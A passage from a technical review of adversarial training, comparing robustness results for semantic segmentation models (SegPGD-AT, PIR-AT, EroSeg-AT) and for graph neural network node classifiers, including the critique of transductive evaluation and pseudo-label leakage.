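| PGD, 7 steps | 74.99% | 16.97% | 69.85% | 22.80% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.45% | 19.23% | 70.21% | 23.13% |

On Cityscapes, SegPGD helps a lot with three steps and hardly at all with seven. Going from three PGD steps to seven raises mIoU by almost 19 points, so SegPGD seems mainly to make up for too few steps there. On Pascal VOC, the gain from SegPGD is larger with seven steps than with three, but it is only about two points.

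A hundred steps of PGD is a much harder test than the six steps Xu and colleagues used, but it is still a single attack. Croce and colleagues couldn't run SEA on the SegPGD-AT models because Gu and colleagues had not released them. Halmosi and colleagues therefore retrained the models with the published code and ran their set of ten attacks on them at about 8/255.

The researchers already suspected that these segmentation models were not robust, because image classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images when they gain robustness, and these models had lost very little. They also trained versions on adversarial images only. The table gives PSPNet's scores on clean and attacked images.

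| Training attack | Adversarial share | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50% | 91.23% → 0.51% | 66.73% → 0.06% | 92.52% → 0.03% | 61.85% → 0.04% |
| PGD | 100% | 79.26% → 39.25% | 24.31% → 5.37% | 83.83% → 51.45% | 32.74% → 16.37% |
| SegPGD | 50% | 88.19% → 0.19% | 51.59% → 0.02% | 91.77% → 0.01% | 59.71% → 0.01% |
| SegPGD | 100% | 79.12% → 46.15% | 23.27% → 5.88% | 83.32% → 69.84% | 31.19% → 20.29% |

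Robustness here depends on the share of adversarial images in training. Models trained on batches that are half clean images all fall to about zero pixel accuracy, whichever attack they trained against, while models trained only on adversarial images all keep some accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues also measured the smallest change that defeats each model. The half-clean models withstood changes of up to about 0.5/255, and ordinary models up to about 0.25/255. Both limits are smaller than one brightness level, so the difference has no practical value.

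In these experiments, training only on adversarial images greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. On Pascal VOC, clean mIoU falls from 66.73% to 24.31% with PGD training. The PGD-trained model's clean pixel accuracy of 79.26% is only about five points above what labelling every pixel as background would give. The model has mostly learned to recognise the background and keep labelling it correctly under attack, as it gets only 40.6% of foreground pixels right without an attack and 8.2% under attack.

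It isn't obvious why clean images do so much harm, since TRADES also has a loss term for clean images and produces robust image classifiers. Three attack steps may be too few in segmentation. The clean half of each batch would then train the network to rely on fragile features, and the weak attack on the other half would do too little to discourage this. Halmosi and colleagues tested only batches with 50% or 100% adversarial images, apparently always with three steps, so a half-clean recipe with a stronger training attack might not fail in the same way.

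### Attack steps, epochs and a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues also trained on adversarial images only, using PGD with ordinary cross-entropy and a limit of 4/255. They found this was not enough by itself. Their first attempts needed more epochs than ordinary training and up to five attack steps, so training took a lot of computation.

To reduce the computation needed for training, Croce and colleagues changed the network's initial weights. A segmentation network normally starts with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and a head with random weights. The ordinary ConvNeXt-T classifier they used as a backbone has 80.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0.0% under attack at 4/255. They replaced it with an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T, which has 72.7% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy, and then trained the whole network adversarially as before. They call this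 PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust models.

Their ablation on Pascal VOC changes one ingredient at a time. All the models combine a ConvNeXt-T backbone with a UPerNet head, and the attacked scores come from SEA. The cost column shows the number of epochs multiplied by one more than the number of attack steps, scaled so that the lowest value is 1.

| Backbone at the start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean mIoU | Accuracy, 4/255 | mIoU, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, 8/255 |
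|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 1 | 77.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 75.9% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 50.2% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 6 | 76.3% | 86.5% | 59.6% | 44.1% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 2 | 73.1% | 86.7% | 59.0% | 65.3% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 75.2% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 71.7% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 12 | 75.5% | 88.6% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 35.1% |

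The first recipe reaches only 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255, the limit used in training, even though all its training images were adversarial. A robust backbone or five attack steps alone raises accuracy to 86.7%, and training for six times as many epochs alone raises it to 86.5%. The three changes therefore work about equally well at this limit, but only the robust backbone doesn't lengthen the segmentation training.

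At a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the limit used in training, a model trained with five attack steps from an ordinary backbone keeps 65.3% accuracy, while one trained with two steps from a robust backbone keeps 50.2%. A robust backbone therefore doesn't fully replace the extra steps.

With five steps, training for 50 epochs from a robust backbone gives almost the same results as 300 epochs from an ordinary one, using a sixth of the computation. This excludes the computation needed to train the robust classifier, but such classifiers are free to download and one can be used for many segmentation models.

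The failure of the first recipe surprised Croce and colleagues, because 50 epochs with two steps are enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier. Dataset size may partly explain the failure. Their Pascal VOC training set has 8,498 images, so 50 epochs provide about 425,000 training examples. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images, so 50 epochs provide about 64 million. A robust backbone has already had training of that length, and the segmentation network only has to keep what the backbone learned.

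This would also explain why more epochs help. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy in image classifiers peaks early and then declines. In the segmentation ablation, longer runs finish at least as well as short ones that start from the same ordinary backbone. But Croce and colleagues report only the final models, so robustness may still have peaked earlier and then declined.

Results are similar on ADE20K, which has far more classes. After 128 epochs with two steps, pixel accuracy at 4/255 is 0.4% when training starts from an ordinary backbone and 45.9% when it starts from a robust one. With five steps, 32 epochs from a robust backbone give 56.2%, and 128 epochs from an ordinary backbone give 52.2%. The same five-step comparison for Segmenter, a transformer-based network, gives 55.5% and 49.0%.

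The PSPNet results are weaker evidence of the backbone's effect. A PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 backbone kept 81.5% accuracy and 47.7% mIoU at 4/255, while the PSPNet models of Xu and colleagues fell to zero on both measures. But Croce and colleagues also changed the batches, the number of steps and the training limit, any of which could have contributed to the improvement.

### The best models, and what pixel accuracy hides

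The table shows scores for the strongest models Croce and colleagues trained, all using PIR-AT with five attack steps. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU. The attack is SEA.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
| Pascal VOC | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | 93.1% / 76.6% | 89.1% / 66.0% | 71.0% / 36.4% |
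| ADE20K | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 70.5% / 31.7% | 55.5% / 17.2% | 26.4% / 4.9% |
| ADE20K | Segmenter, ViT-S | 69.1% / 28.7% | 55.3% / 14.9% | 33.3% / 5.3% |

The figures come from the paper's table of final models, where the first model's clean mIoU is 75.2%. The ablation lists the same figure, but the comparison of attacks lists 75.9%, which is the two-step model's clean mIoU in the ablation. A larger ADE20K network with a ConvNeXt-S backbone appears only in an appendix, with 56.8% accuracy and 17.9% mIoU at 4/255.

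On ADE20K at 4/255, the UPerNet model labels 55.5% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU is 17.2%. Part of this gap exists even without an attack, so it is fairer to compare each score with its own clean value. At 4/255 the model keeps 79% of its clean pixel accuracy and 54% of its clean mIoU, and at 8/255 it keeps 37% and 15%. Pixel accuracy therefore greatly understates the damage to rare and small classes, because a few common classes cover most of the pixels.

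The choice of measure can change which training recipe looks better. With the same ADE20K network and a robust backbone, 32 epochs gave 56.2% pixel accuracy and 13.7% mIoU at 4/255, while 128 epochs gave 55.5% and 17.2%. A developer who looked only at pixel accuracy would choose 32 epochs and get about a fifth less mIoU.

The usual mIoU can also make these models look more robust than they are, because losing small objects barely lowers it. When mIoU is averaged over images instead, the Pascal VOC model with the ConvNeXt-T backbone falls from 74.07% without an attack to 13.20% under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues. That is no better than the 13.31% of the PSPNet they had trained only on SegPGD images, although the usual mIoU under attack is 32.79% for the ConvNeXt-T model and 5.88% for the PSPNet.

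The two models differ mainly on large objects, which the PIR-AT model protects much better than the PSPNet. In one pair of photographs, the attacks completely erased several small birds but left much of a large bird in place. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PIR-AT, because its model was tested at twice the limit it had trained with, and the PSPNet at about its own training limit. Even so, a model that loses most small objects under attack would be a poor choice for spotting distant pedestrians.

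### The cost in clean accuracy

On Pascal VOC, the same UPerNet with ordinary training has 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU on clean images. PIR-AT with five steps and 50 epochs lowers these scores by 0.7 and 2.0 points. With the same amount of adversarial training from an ordinary backbone, they drop by 1.5 and 4.1 points, so the robust backbone improves clean scores as well as robust ones.

The cost is higher on ADE20K. The ordinary model there has 75.5% accuracy and 41.1% mIoU, and PIR-AT lowers these to 70.5% and 31.7%, which is almost a quarter of the mIoU. (Published ADE20K scores are usually higher because most researchers ignore background pixels. Croce and colleagues include them as an extra class, since a real attacker can alter those pixels too. Their ordinary model has 80.2% and 43.8% when the background is left out.)

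Both losses are much smaller than the roughly 40 points of Pascal VOC mIoU that Halmosi and colleagues' PSPNet models lost. Those models were older networks that started from an ordinary backbone and trained with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, twice Croce and colleagues' limit. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributes, but the ablation suggests that the starting backbone accounts for only a small part, because the UPerNet trained from an ordinary one still has 73.1% clean mIoU.

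If adversarial training barely lowers a model's clean accuracy, the model may not be robust. The two-step model from an ordinary backbone had 77.4% clean mIoU, slightly more than ordinary training gives, and almost no robustness. DDC-AT also lost less than a point of clean mIoU.

### Why better attack losses did not improve training

Croce and colleagues tried the losses from their own attacks in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. To see why, it helps to separate the two places where a loss appears:

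$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[L_{\text{out}}(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{in}}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The inner loss guides the attack, and the outer loss guides updates to the model's parameters. The min-max objective uses the same loss for both.

The gradient of the Jensen–Shannon loss vanishes on pixels that are already badly wrong. This helps an attacker, who wants to ignore those pixels, but it is harmful in an outer loss because those pixels are where correction matters most. For a two-class pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy gradient is nearly 300 times as large as the Jensen–Shannon gradient. Masked cross-entropy would be an even worse outer loss, since it would train the model only on pixels it already labels correctly.

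This explains why the new losses should not replace cross-entropy in the outer problem, but it doesn't rule them out for the inner one. SegPGD-AT uses a reweighted loss for the inner attack and plain cross-entropy for the outer update. In the adversarial-only experiments, changing the inner attack from PGD to SegPGD raised pixel accuracy under attack on Cityscapes from 51.45% to 69.84% for PSPNet and from 48.38% to 68.76% for DeepLabv3, another common network. The gains on Pascal VOC were smaller, at 6.9 and 1.9 points.

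A better attack can therefore help when training uses only three attack steps. It may help less with five steps, which would fit what Croce and colleagues found. Theory gives little guidance, because the argument from Danskin's theorem assumes that the inner and outer losses are the same.

Several methods that helped image classifiers have not yet been tried on segmentation models. Croce and colleagues leave these methods, which include using unlabelled and synthetic images, to later work.

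### EroSeg-AT

A more recent recipe again changes the inner attack. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, argue that SegPGD is wrong to treat all correctly labelled pixels alike. They measure a pixel's confidence by the highest class probability the model gives it, and found that attacking correct pixels with a confidence of 1 achieves very little. Their attack, EroSeg, therefore starts with the uncertain pixels and spreads from there:

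1. Select the pixels that the model labels correctly with a confidence below a threshold, initially 0.8.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the cross-entropy of the selected pixels, with a weight of 0.7 for foreground pixels and 0.3 for background.
3. Raise the threshold so that more confident pixels join the selection, and repeat.

The threshold at step t is

$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},\qquad \tau_0=0.8,\quad \beta=0.8,$$

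which gives about 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 for the first three steps. Song and colleagues expect the spread to matter because a segmentation network uses neighbouring pixels to correct isolated errors. Once the uncertain pixels near an object's edge are wrong, they offer less support to the pixels further in.

EroSeg-AT uses this attack during training. The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC after training with seven-step attacks at a limit of 8/255. C&W is an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, and RP-PGD is a 2025 attack that focuses on object regions and boundaries.

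| Training attack | Clean | C&W | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.84% | 52.63% | 38.01% | 25.13% |
| SegPGD | 67.94% | 52.26% | 36.86% | 24.55% |
| CosPGD | 66.07% | 51.57% | 37.22% | 25.08% |
| RP-PGD | 69.28% | 52.77% | 39.06% | 26.01% |
| EroSeg | 71.49% | 54.62% | 39.88% | 26.59% |

EroSeg-AT has the highest mIoU under every attack, on both datasets and both networks. Song and colleagues report that it averages 30.86% under attack with three training steps and 34.00% with seven, compared with averages of 28.65% and 31.53% across the four existing methods. The best of those four, RP-PGD, averages 29.8% and 32.7%, so EroSeg-AT improves on it by only a little more than one point.

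In this table, SegPGD is slightly worse than plain PGD as a training attack, whereas Gu and colleagues found the opposite. Small differences between training attacks evidently depend on the set-up.

Song and colleagues tested the trained models with only the three attacks in the table, none of which is close to SEA in strength. Twenty steps of PGD are too few to establish robustness, since the Cityscapes model that Gu and colleagues trained with three-step PGD lost most of its remaining mIoU between 20 and 100 steps. The EroSeg-AT objective adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, much like the half-clean recipes that collapsed under stronger attacks.

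The improvement on clean images is more certain because it doesn't depend on the choice of attack. With seven steps on Pascal VOC, DeepLabv3 loses 4.7 points of clean mIoU with EroSeg-AT and 10.4 with PGD. But DDC-AT also kept its clean mIoU high and had no robustness when later tested with SEA, so EroSeg-AT needs the same test.

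## Node classification: what is perturbed, and why early robustness results misled

A node classifier labels the nodes of a graph using each node's features and its links to other nodes. The usual test data are citation networks such as Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven research fields and 5,278 links between them. A paper's features record which words it contains. In a common version of the task, the training labels cover only 140 papers, and the model predicts the fields of the rest.

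Links help the classifier because papers tend to cite others in the same field. But an attacker can also add a false link, which can change a paper's predicted field without changing the paper itself.

### A graph convolution on four nodes

Most of the work below uses the graph convolutional network (GCN), whose layers replace each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, write a layer as

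$$H^{(k)}=\sigma\big(\tilde A\,H^{(k-1)}W^{\top}\big),\qquad \tilde A=\hat D^{-1/2}(A+I)\hat D^{-1/2}.$$

H⁽⁰⁾ holds the input features, W holds the trained weights, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so its own features count too. The diagonal matrix D̂ holds each node's number of links d, including the link to itself. Node i therefore gives its neighbour j a weight of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ).

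Take four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4, with one feature each: 1, 2, −1 and −4. Use a single layer with W = 1 and no σ, and let a positive score mean class A and a negative score class B. Nodes 1 and 2 really belong to A, and nodes 3 and 4 to B. The end nodes have d = 2 and the middle ones d = 3, so node 1 scores

$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac1{\sqrt6}\times2\approx1.32.$$

Now an attacker adds a link between nodes 1 and 4. Every node then has d = 3, so every weight becomes 1/3 and node 1's score is (1 + 2 − 4)/3 ≈ −0.33.

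| Node | Feature | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.32 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.30 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −4 | −2.41 | −1.33 |

One added link has put node 1 in the wrong class. It has also changed the scores of nodes 2 and 3, whose own links are unchanged, because the weights depend on how many links their neighbours have. With two layers, a common choice, each prediction depends on nodes up to two links away, so a single change affects more distant nodes.

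### Features, hidden representations and links

An attacker could also change the features. Lowering the features of nodes 1 and 2 by about 1.45 each would change node 1's class in the original graph. The attacker can find such changes by following a gradient, as with pixels or word embeddings. But when the features record which words a paper contains, a slightly altered value usually doesn't correspond to any real paper.

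The hidden representations are the numbers that pass between layers. An attacker who can only tamper with the graph has no direct access to them, so perturbing them is purely a training technique. Most attackers would want to change the graph's links.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that perturbing the hidden representations covers the other cases. Leaving out σ, a change ΔX to the features gives

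$$A(X+\Delta_X)W=AXW+A\,\Delta_X W=H+\Delta_H,$$

and a change to the links can be rewritten in the same way. The algebra is right, but it only shows that every change to the links produces some change in H. Training against small changes in H need not cover it. If the four scores above are treated as a hidden layer, the added link changes them by −1.65, −0.07, +0.30 and +1.07. Together that is a distance of about 2.0, when the original list of scores has a length of only 3.1. A limit large enough to include this one link would also permit changes to H that no change of links could produce.

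### Perturbing features to improve clean accuracy

The first wave of work, in 2019, perturbed features. Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, start from the observation that a perturbation spreads: altering the features of a node's neighbours can make the model mislabel the node even if its own features stay the same. Their method, GraphAT, looks for the small change r to a node's features that makes its prediction differ most from its neighbours' predictions:

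$$r_i=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} d\big(f(x_i+r),\,f(x_j)\big).$$

Here 𝒩ᵢ is the set of node i's neighbours and d measures how far two predictions disagree. Training then adds this disagreement to the ordinary loss and reduces both. The search needs no labels, so it can use every node in the graph.

Feng and colleagues describe adversarial training as a "dynamic regularization technique", and their main result is on clean accuracy, where GraphAT beat ordinary GCN training by 4.51%, with larger gains on nodes with few links. The method assumes that neighbours should get similar labels. This suits a citation network but offers no obvious protection against false links, since it would pull the prediction for node 1 in the example towards that for node 4.

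*Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, 2019) applies virtual adversarial training, the label-free method that Miyato and colleagues used on film reviews, and addresses the problem of overlapping perturbations. In a two-layer GCN, the perturbation made for one node alters the features of every node within two links of it. Perturbations made for all the nodes at once therefore add up on the same features. Their sum can exceed the size limit, and it is no longer the worst case for any particular node.

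There are two proposed remedies. The sample-based version picks a set of nodes, for instance 100, that are too far apart for their perturbations to overlap. The optimisation-based version adjusts the perturbations of all nodes jointly over ten steps, with a penalty on their total size. These are the clean accuracies, averaged over ten runs for the perturbed models. Citeseer and Pubmed are further citation networks, and Nell is a knowledge graph.

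| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 66.0% |
| Random perturbations | 82.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 65.9% |
| Plain virtual adversarial training | 82.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Sample-based | 83.4% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| Optimisation-based | 83.6% | 74.0% | 79.9% | 67.1% |

Random noise alone accounts for 0.8 of the 2.1 points gained on Cora, but produces no gain on Nell. Deng and colleagues also claim robustness, because adversarial perturbations of the features shift the trained model's predictions less than an ordinary GCN's. Their test measures how stable the predictions are, not how many stay correct, and it uses the same kind of perturbation as the training. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) also aims to improve generalisation. One of its variants saves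 time by perturbing only the sparse elements of each node's features.

Yang and colleagues' 2025 method, PerturbEmbedding, adds its perturbations to the hidden representations. One version uses random noise. The other trains a second network to produce perturbations that raise the loss. Both usually improve clean accuracy. On Cora, a GCN rises from 87.28% to 88.13% with random noise and to 87.81% with adversarial perturbations. (These figures are higher than Deng and colleagues' because many more papers have labels during training.)

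Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, the random version of PerturbEmbedding did better in 11 and the adversarial version in 10. Searching for the worst-case perturbation seems to improve clean accuracy little more than random noise does. One exception is Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, where adversarial perturbations raised a GCN's accuracy from 50.72% to 56.52% and random ones only to 51.12%. When Yang and colleagues compare PerturbEmbedding with rival methods, they list whichever version scored higher on each dataset, which biases the comparison in its favour.

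The same comparison shows how much the older methods depend on neighbours being alike. On Squirrel, where linked pages usually belong to different classes, a GCN's clean accuracy fell to 27.91% with a method labelled VAT (apparently GraphAT) and to 39.02% with Xu and colleagues' link-based training.

Yang and colleagues' evaluation includes accuracy on altered graphs, unlike the headline results of the 2019 papers. They added random links to two datasets and ran two attacks on three datasets, changing 5% of the links. They report that PerturbEmbedding was the most robust to the random links. They do not say whether the attacks chose which links to alter for each trained model or reused changes chosen for another model. If the changes were reused, the results show only how well each model resists attacks designed for a different one.

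### Training against changed links

Xu and colleagues (not the team behind DDC-AT) were after robustness to changed links, and found a way to use PGD on them. They write the altered graph as

$$A'=A+C\circ S,$$

where S has a 1 for every pair of nodes whose link status the attacker changes. C has +1 where there is no link, so that a change adds one, and −1 where there is a link, so that a change removes it. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. A budget of 5% of its existing links allows 263 changes, so the number of possible combinations is astronomical, and there is no small step between 0 and 1 for a gradient to follow.

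The attack therefore lets each entry of S take any value between 0 and 1, as if an attacker could add three-tenths of a link. The GCN can still compute with fractional links, so the loss has a usable gradient.

1. Move the values in the direction that raises the model's loss.
2. Project them back into the permitted set, by subtracting the same amount μ from every value and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. The program picks μ so that the total stays within the budget.
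3. After the last step, treat the values as probabilities and draw 20 graphs with whole links. Keep the most damaging one that respects the budget.

Suppose four possible changes to a graph have the values 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 after a gradient step, and the budget is one change. Subtracting 0.55 from each and clipping gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. A random draw then includes the first change with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. It includes both with probability 3/16, and the program discards that graph because it exceeds the budget.

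This attack was much more effective than the simple alternatives. By changing 5% of the links, it raised a GCN's error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack raised it to 25.2%, and a rule of thumb that deletes links within classes and adds links between them raised it to only 18.9%.

For adversarial training, the program takes 20 attack steps on the fractional graph, updates the model's weights once, and repeats this 1,000 times. Xu and colleagues also doubled the number of hidden units to 32, following Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs a larger network. Error under the 5% attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer, with almost no change on the unaltered graphs. They then varied both budgets on Cora, which gave these error rates:

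| Attacker's budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 32.7% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Adversarial training protects against only a narrow range of attack sizes. Training with a 5% budget reduces error by about six points under a 5% attack, but by almost nothing under a 10% attack. Training with a 20% budget gives worse results against small attacks than training with a 5% budget. Within the training budget, however, the method appeared to remove more than half of the attack's effect on Cora without lowering clean accuracy.

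### A defence that stores the graph

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that results like these provide little evidence of robustness because the tests were transductive. In a transductive test, the test nodes are already in the training graph with their features and links, and only their labels are hidden, whereas in an inductive test they arrive after training. All eight earlier papers on adversarial training that they list, including GraphAT, batch virtual adversarial training and Xu and colleagues' paper, used transductive tests.

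If the attacker changes the graph only after training, a defender in the transductive setting has already seen the clean version. The defender can save a copy and run the model on it at test time, ignoring whatever graph is supplied then.

Let 𝒢 be the clean graph and ℬ(𝒢) the set of graphs the attacker may produce. Write L₀/₁(f) for a model's errors on the test nodes of the clean graph, and L_adv(f) for its errors on the worst graph in ℬ(𝒢). If f̃ is the model f with the saved copy added, Gosch and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that for any f,

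$$L_{0/1}(f)=L_{0/1}(\tilde f)=L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde f).$$

The proof is that f̃ always returns the predictions f makes on the clean graph, and the attacker cannot change those. In the four-node example, node 1 keeps its score of 1.32 however many links the attacker adds.

Proposition 2 concerns the min-max problem that adversarial training tries to solve. Let θ* be the parameters with the fewest errors on the clean graph, and assume that the attacker is allowed to leave the graph alone. Then

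$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

The attacker can leave the graph unchanged, so a model makes at least as many errors under attack as on the clean graph. No choice of parameters can therefore bring the error under attack below the lowest clean error. By Proposition 1, a model with ordinary training and a saved copy of the data reaches that level, so no adversarially trained model of the same type can do better.

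A stronger or better-adapted attack would expose the failures caused by weak attacks, but not this one, because a defence that uses the stored graph withstands every permitted change. A model can therefore get a perfect score on this test without learning anything about coping with false links. An image classifier could do the same if it had seen the test images in advance and could look up the clean original of each altered one. In the inductive setting, the stored graph does not contain the new nodes or their links, so this method fails and neither proposition holds.

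### How pseudo-labels leak the clean graph

Nobody had built a defence that used a saved copy of the clean graph, and Xu and colleagues' model made many errors under attack. But information about the clean graph can enter a model's parameters in a less obvious way.

Only 140 papers in Cora have labels for training, so researchers often use self-training, as some do with image classifiers. Here an ordinary model f_θ′ labels all the other nodes, and a new model trains on the true labels and these pseudo-labels together. Combined with adversarial training, the objective becomes

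$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde{\mathcal G}\in\mathcal B(\mathcal G)}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal G})_i,\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal G})_i,\,f_{\theta'}(\mathcal G)_i\big)\Big\}.$$

The first sum covers the m labelled nodes, and the second covers the unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled node, the new model learns to reproduce the prediction that an earlier model made on the clean graph. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the model has already been trained to reproduce their clean-graph predictions before the attack.

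Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training on Cora by training a GCN normally, with each method alone, and with both. The training attack was PGD with a budget of 10% of the links. Most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training improved robustness only slightly more, and adversarial training without self-training could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other models, on Citeseer, and with a training budget of 5%. On this evidence, most of the improvement that Xu and colleagues reported was not due to adversarial training.

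A GCN can't fully exploit the leak, because its layers combine neighbours' features in a fixed way whether or not the links are genuine. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give a node's own features and those of nodes at each distance. They combined self-training with an attack that could change as many links as the graph contained. The table gives the model's accuracy on Cora under three attacks. PR-BCD is a gradient attack that works on a random selection of links at each step, and the greedy attack changes one link at a time.

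| Links changed | PGD | PR-BCD | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 25% | 81.8% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| 100% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

These curves are almost flat, and Gosch and colleagues obtained similar ones on Citeseer and on Cora-ML, another citation network. They conclude that the model had stopped relying on the links and had memorised which pseudo-label went with which set of features. Memorisation works only for nodes seen in training, so the model would have to classify a new paper from its words alone.

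The finding doesn't make self-training useless or affect the gains in clean accuracy from perturbed features. Models trained with GraphAT or batch virtual adversarial training are tested on nodes they saw during training, but so is the ordinary GCN in the same comparison. The comparison also involves no attacker, so there are no changes that a model could undo by having memorised the clean graph.

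### Budgets that replace a whole neighbourhood

Gosch and colleagues also object to the perturbation set. Xu and colleagues limited the total number of changed links but not the number at any one node. Gosch and colleagues report that 5% of the links in Cora-ML comes to 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links and most have fewer than three.

The figure 798 seems to count every link twice, once in each direction. Cora-ML has about 2,800 nodes with an average of 5.68 links each, which makes roughly 8,000 links, and 5% of those is about 400. The argument still holds, because replacing both links of a two-link node takes two deletions and two additions, so 400 changes could give 100 such nodes entirely new neighbours. Attackers do concentrate their changes in this way. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN with budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes it misclassified had more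 changed links than they originally had links.

Such changes may break the condition that the node's correct class stays the same. Studies that attack a single node don't usually allow changes far beyond its number of links, and earlier work by Gosch and others on synthetic graphs found that changes that large usually alter what can be inferred from the graph about the node's class. Whether this applies to a citation network is debatable, since falsifying a paper's recorded citations doesn't change its subject. But once all of a paper's links are false, they are no use to the classifier, and the safest response is to ignore them.

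Adversarial training that limits only the total number of changed links teaches models to ignore the links. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network of karate club members and mapped how strongly the nodes influenced one another. With no limit per node, the trained model almost ignored the links, which made it very robust to changed links but of little use as a graph model. When training also limited the changes per node, the model still used the links.

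For most datasets, Gosch and colleagues limit changes to half of a node's links, rounded down, and enforce this with a new attack called LR-BCD. A node with two or three links can have one changed, and a node with a single link can have none. This would forbid the added link in the four-node example, because nodes 1 and 4 had one link each. The limit may be too strict, because a real attacker who can create links would have no reason to spare nodes with few of them, and a single false link affects those nodes most. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for setting the limit and leave it to experts in each application.

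### When a transductive test still means something

The propositions apply to evasion. Under poisoning, the defender trains on a graph the attacker has already changed, so there is no clean version to save. A model that memorised its training graph would memorise the false links too, and any pseudo-labels would come from the altered graph. A transductive test of a poisoning defence can therefore still be informative, provided the defender never had access to the clean graph, even when choosing settings.

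Sometimes the graph is fixed and the defender only wants labels for the nodes already in it. If an attacker might tamper with the graph later, keeping a trusted copy is a sufficient defence, and adversarial training adds nothing. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to later changes matters mainly when a graph also changes for legitimate reasons, as when new papers appear or users make new friends. The defender then can't just restore the old version, and has to accept the new links without knowing which are false.

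Others had noticed related problems before 2023. Gosch and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with pointing out the danger of remembered training data for attacks that insert new nodes, and Scholten and colleagues with pointing it out for certified defences. Gosch and colleagues recommend that all research on evasion in graphs switch to inductive tests. Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper still uses Xu and colleagues' training as a baseline and doesn't cite the critique.

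## Training node classifiers against added and deleted edges

Gosch and colleagues showed that models can score well on transductive tests by memorising, then tested adversarial training again in the inductive setting. They needed an attack that could run on large graphs and limit the edge changes at each node. They also wanted a model that could adapt to false edges better than a GCN can.

### How PR-BCD searches a large graph

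Xu and colleagues' PGD attack stores a value for every pair of nodes. That is manageable for Cora's 3.7 million pairs, but a graph of 170,000 nodes has about 14 billion. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler et al., 2021) solved this problem by introducing projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which also gives each pair a value between 0 and 1 but works on only a small random block of pairs at a time.

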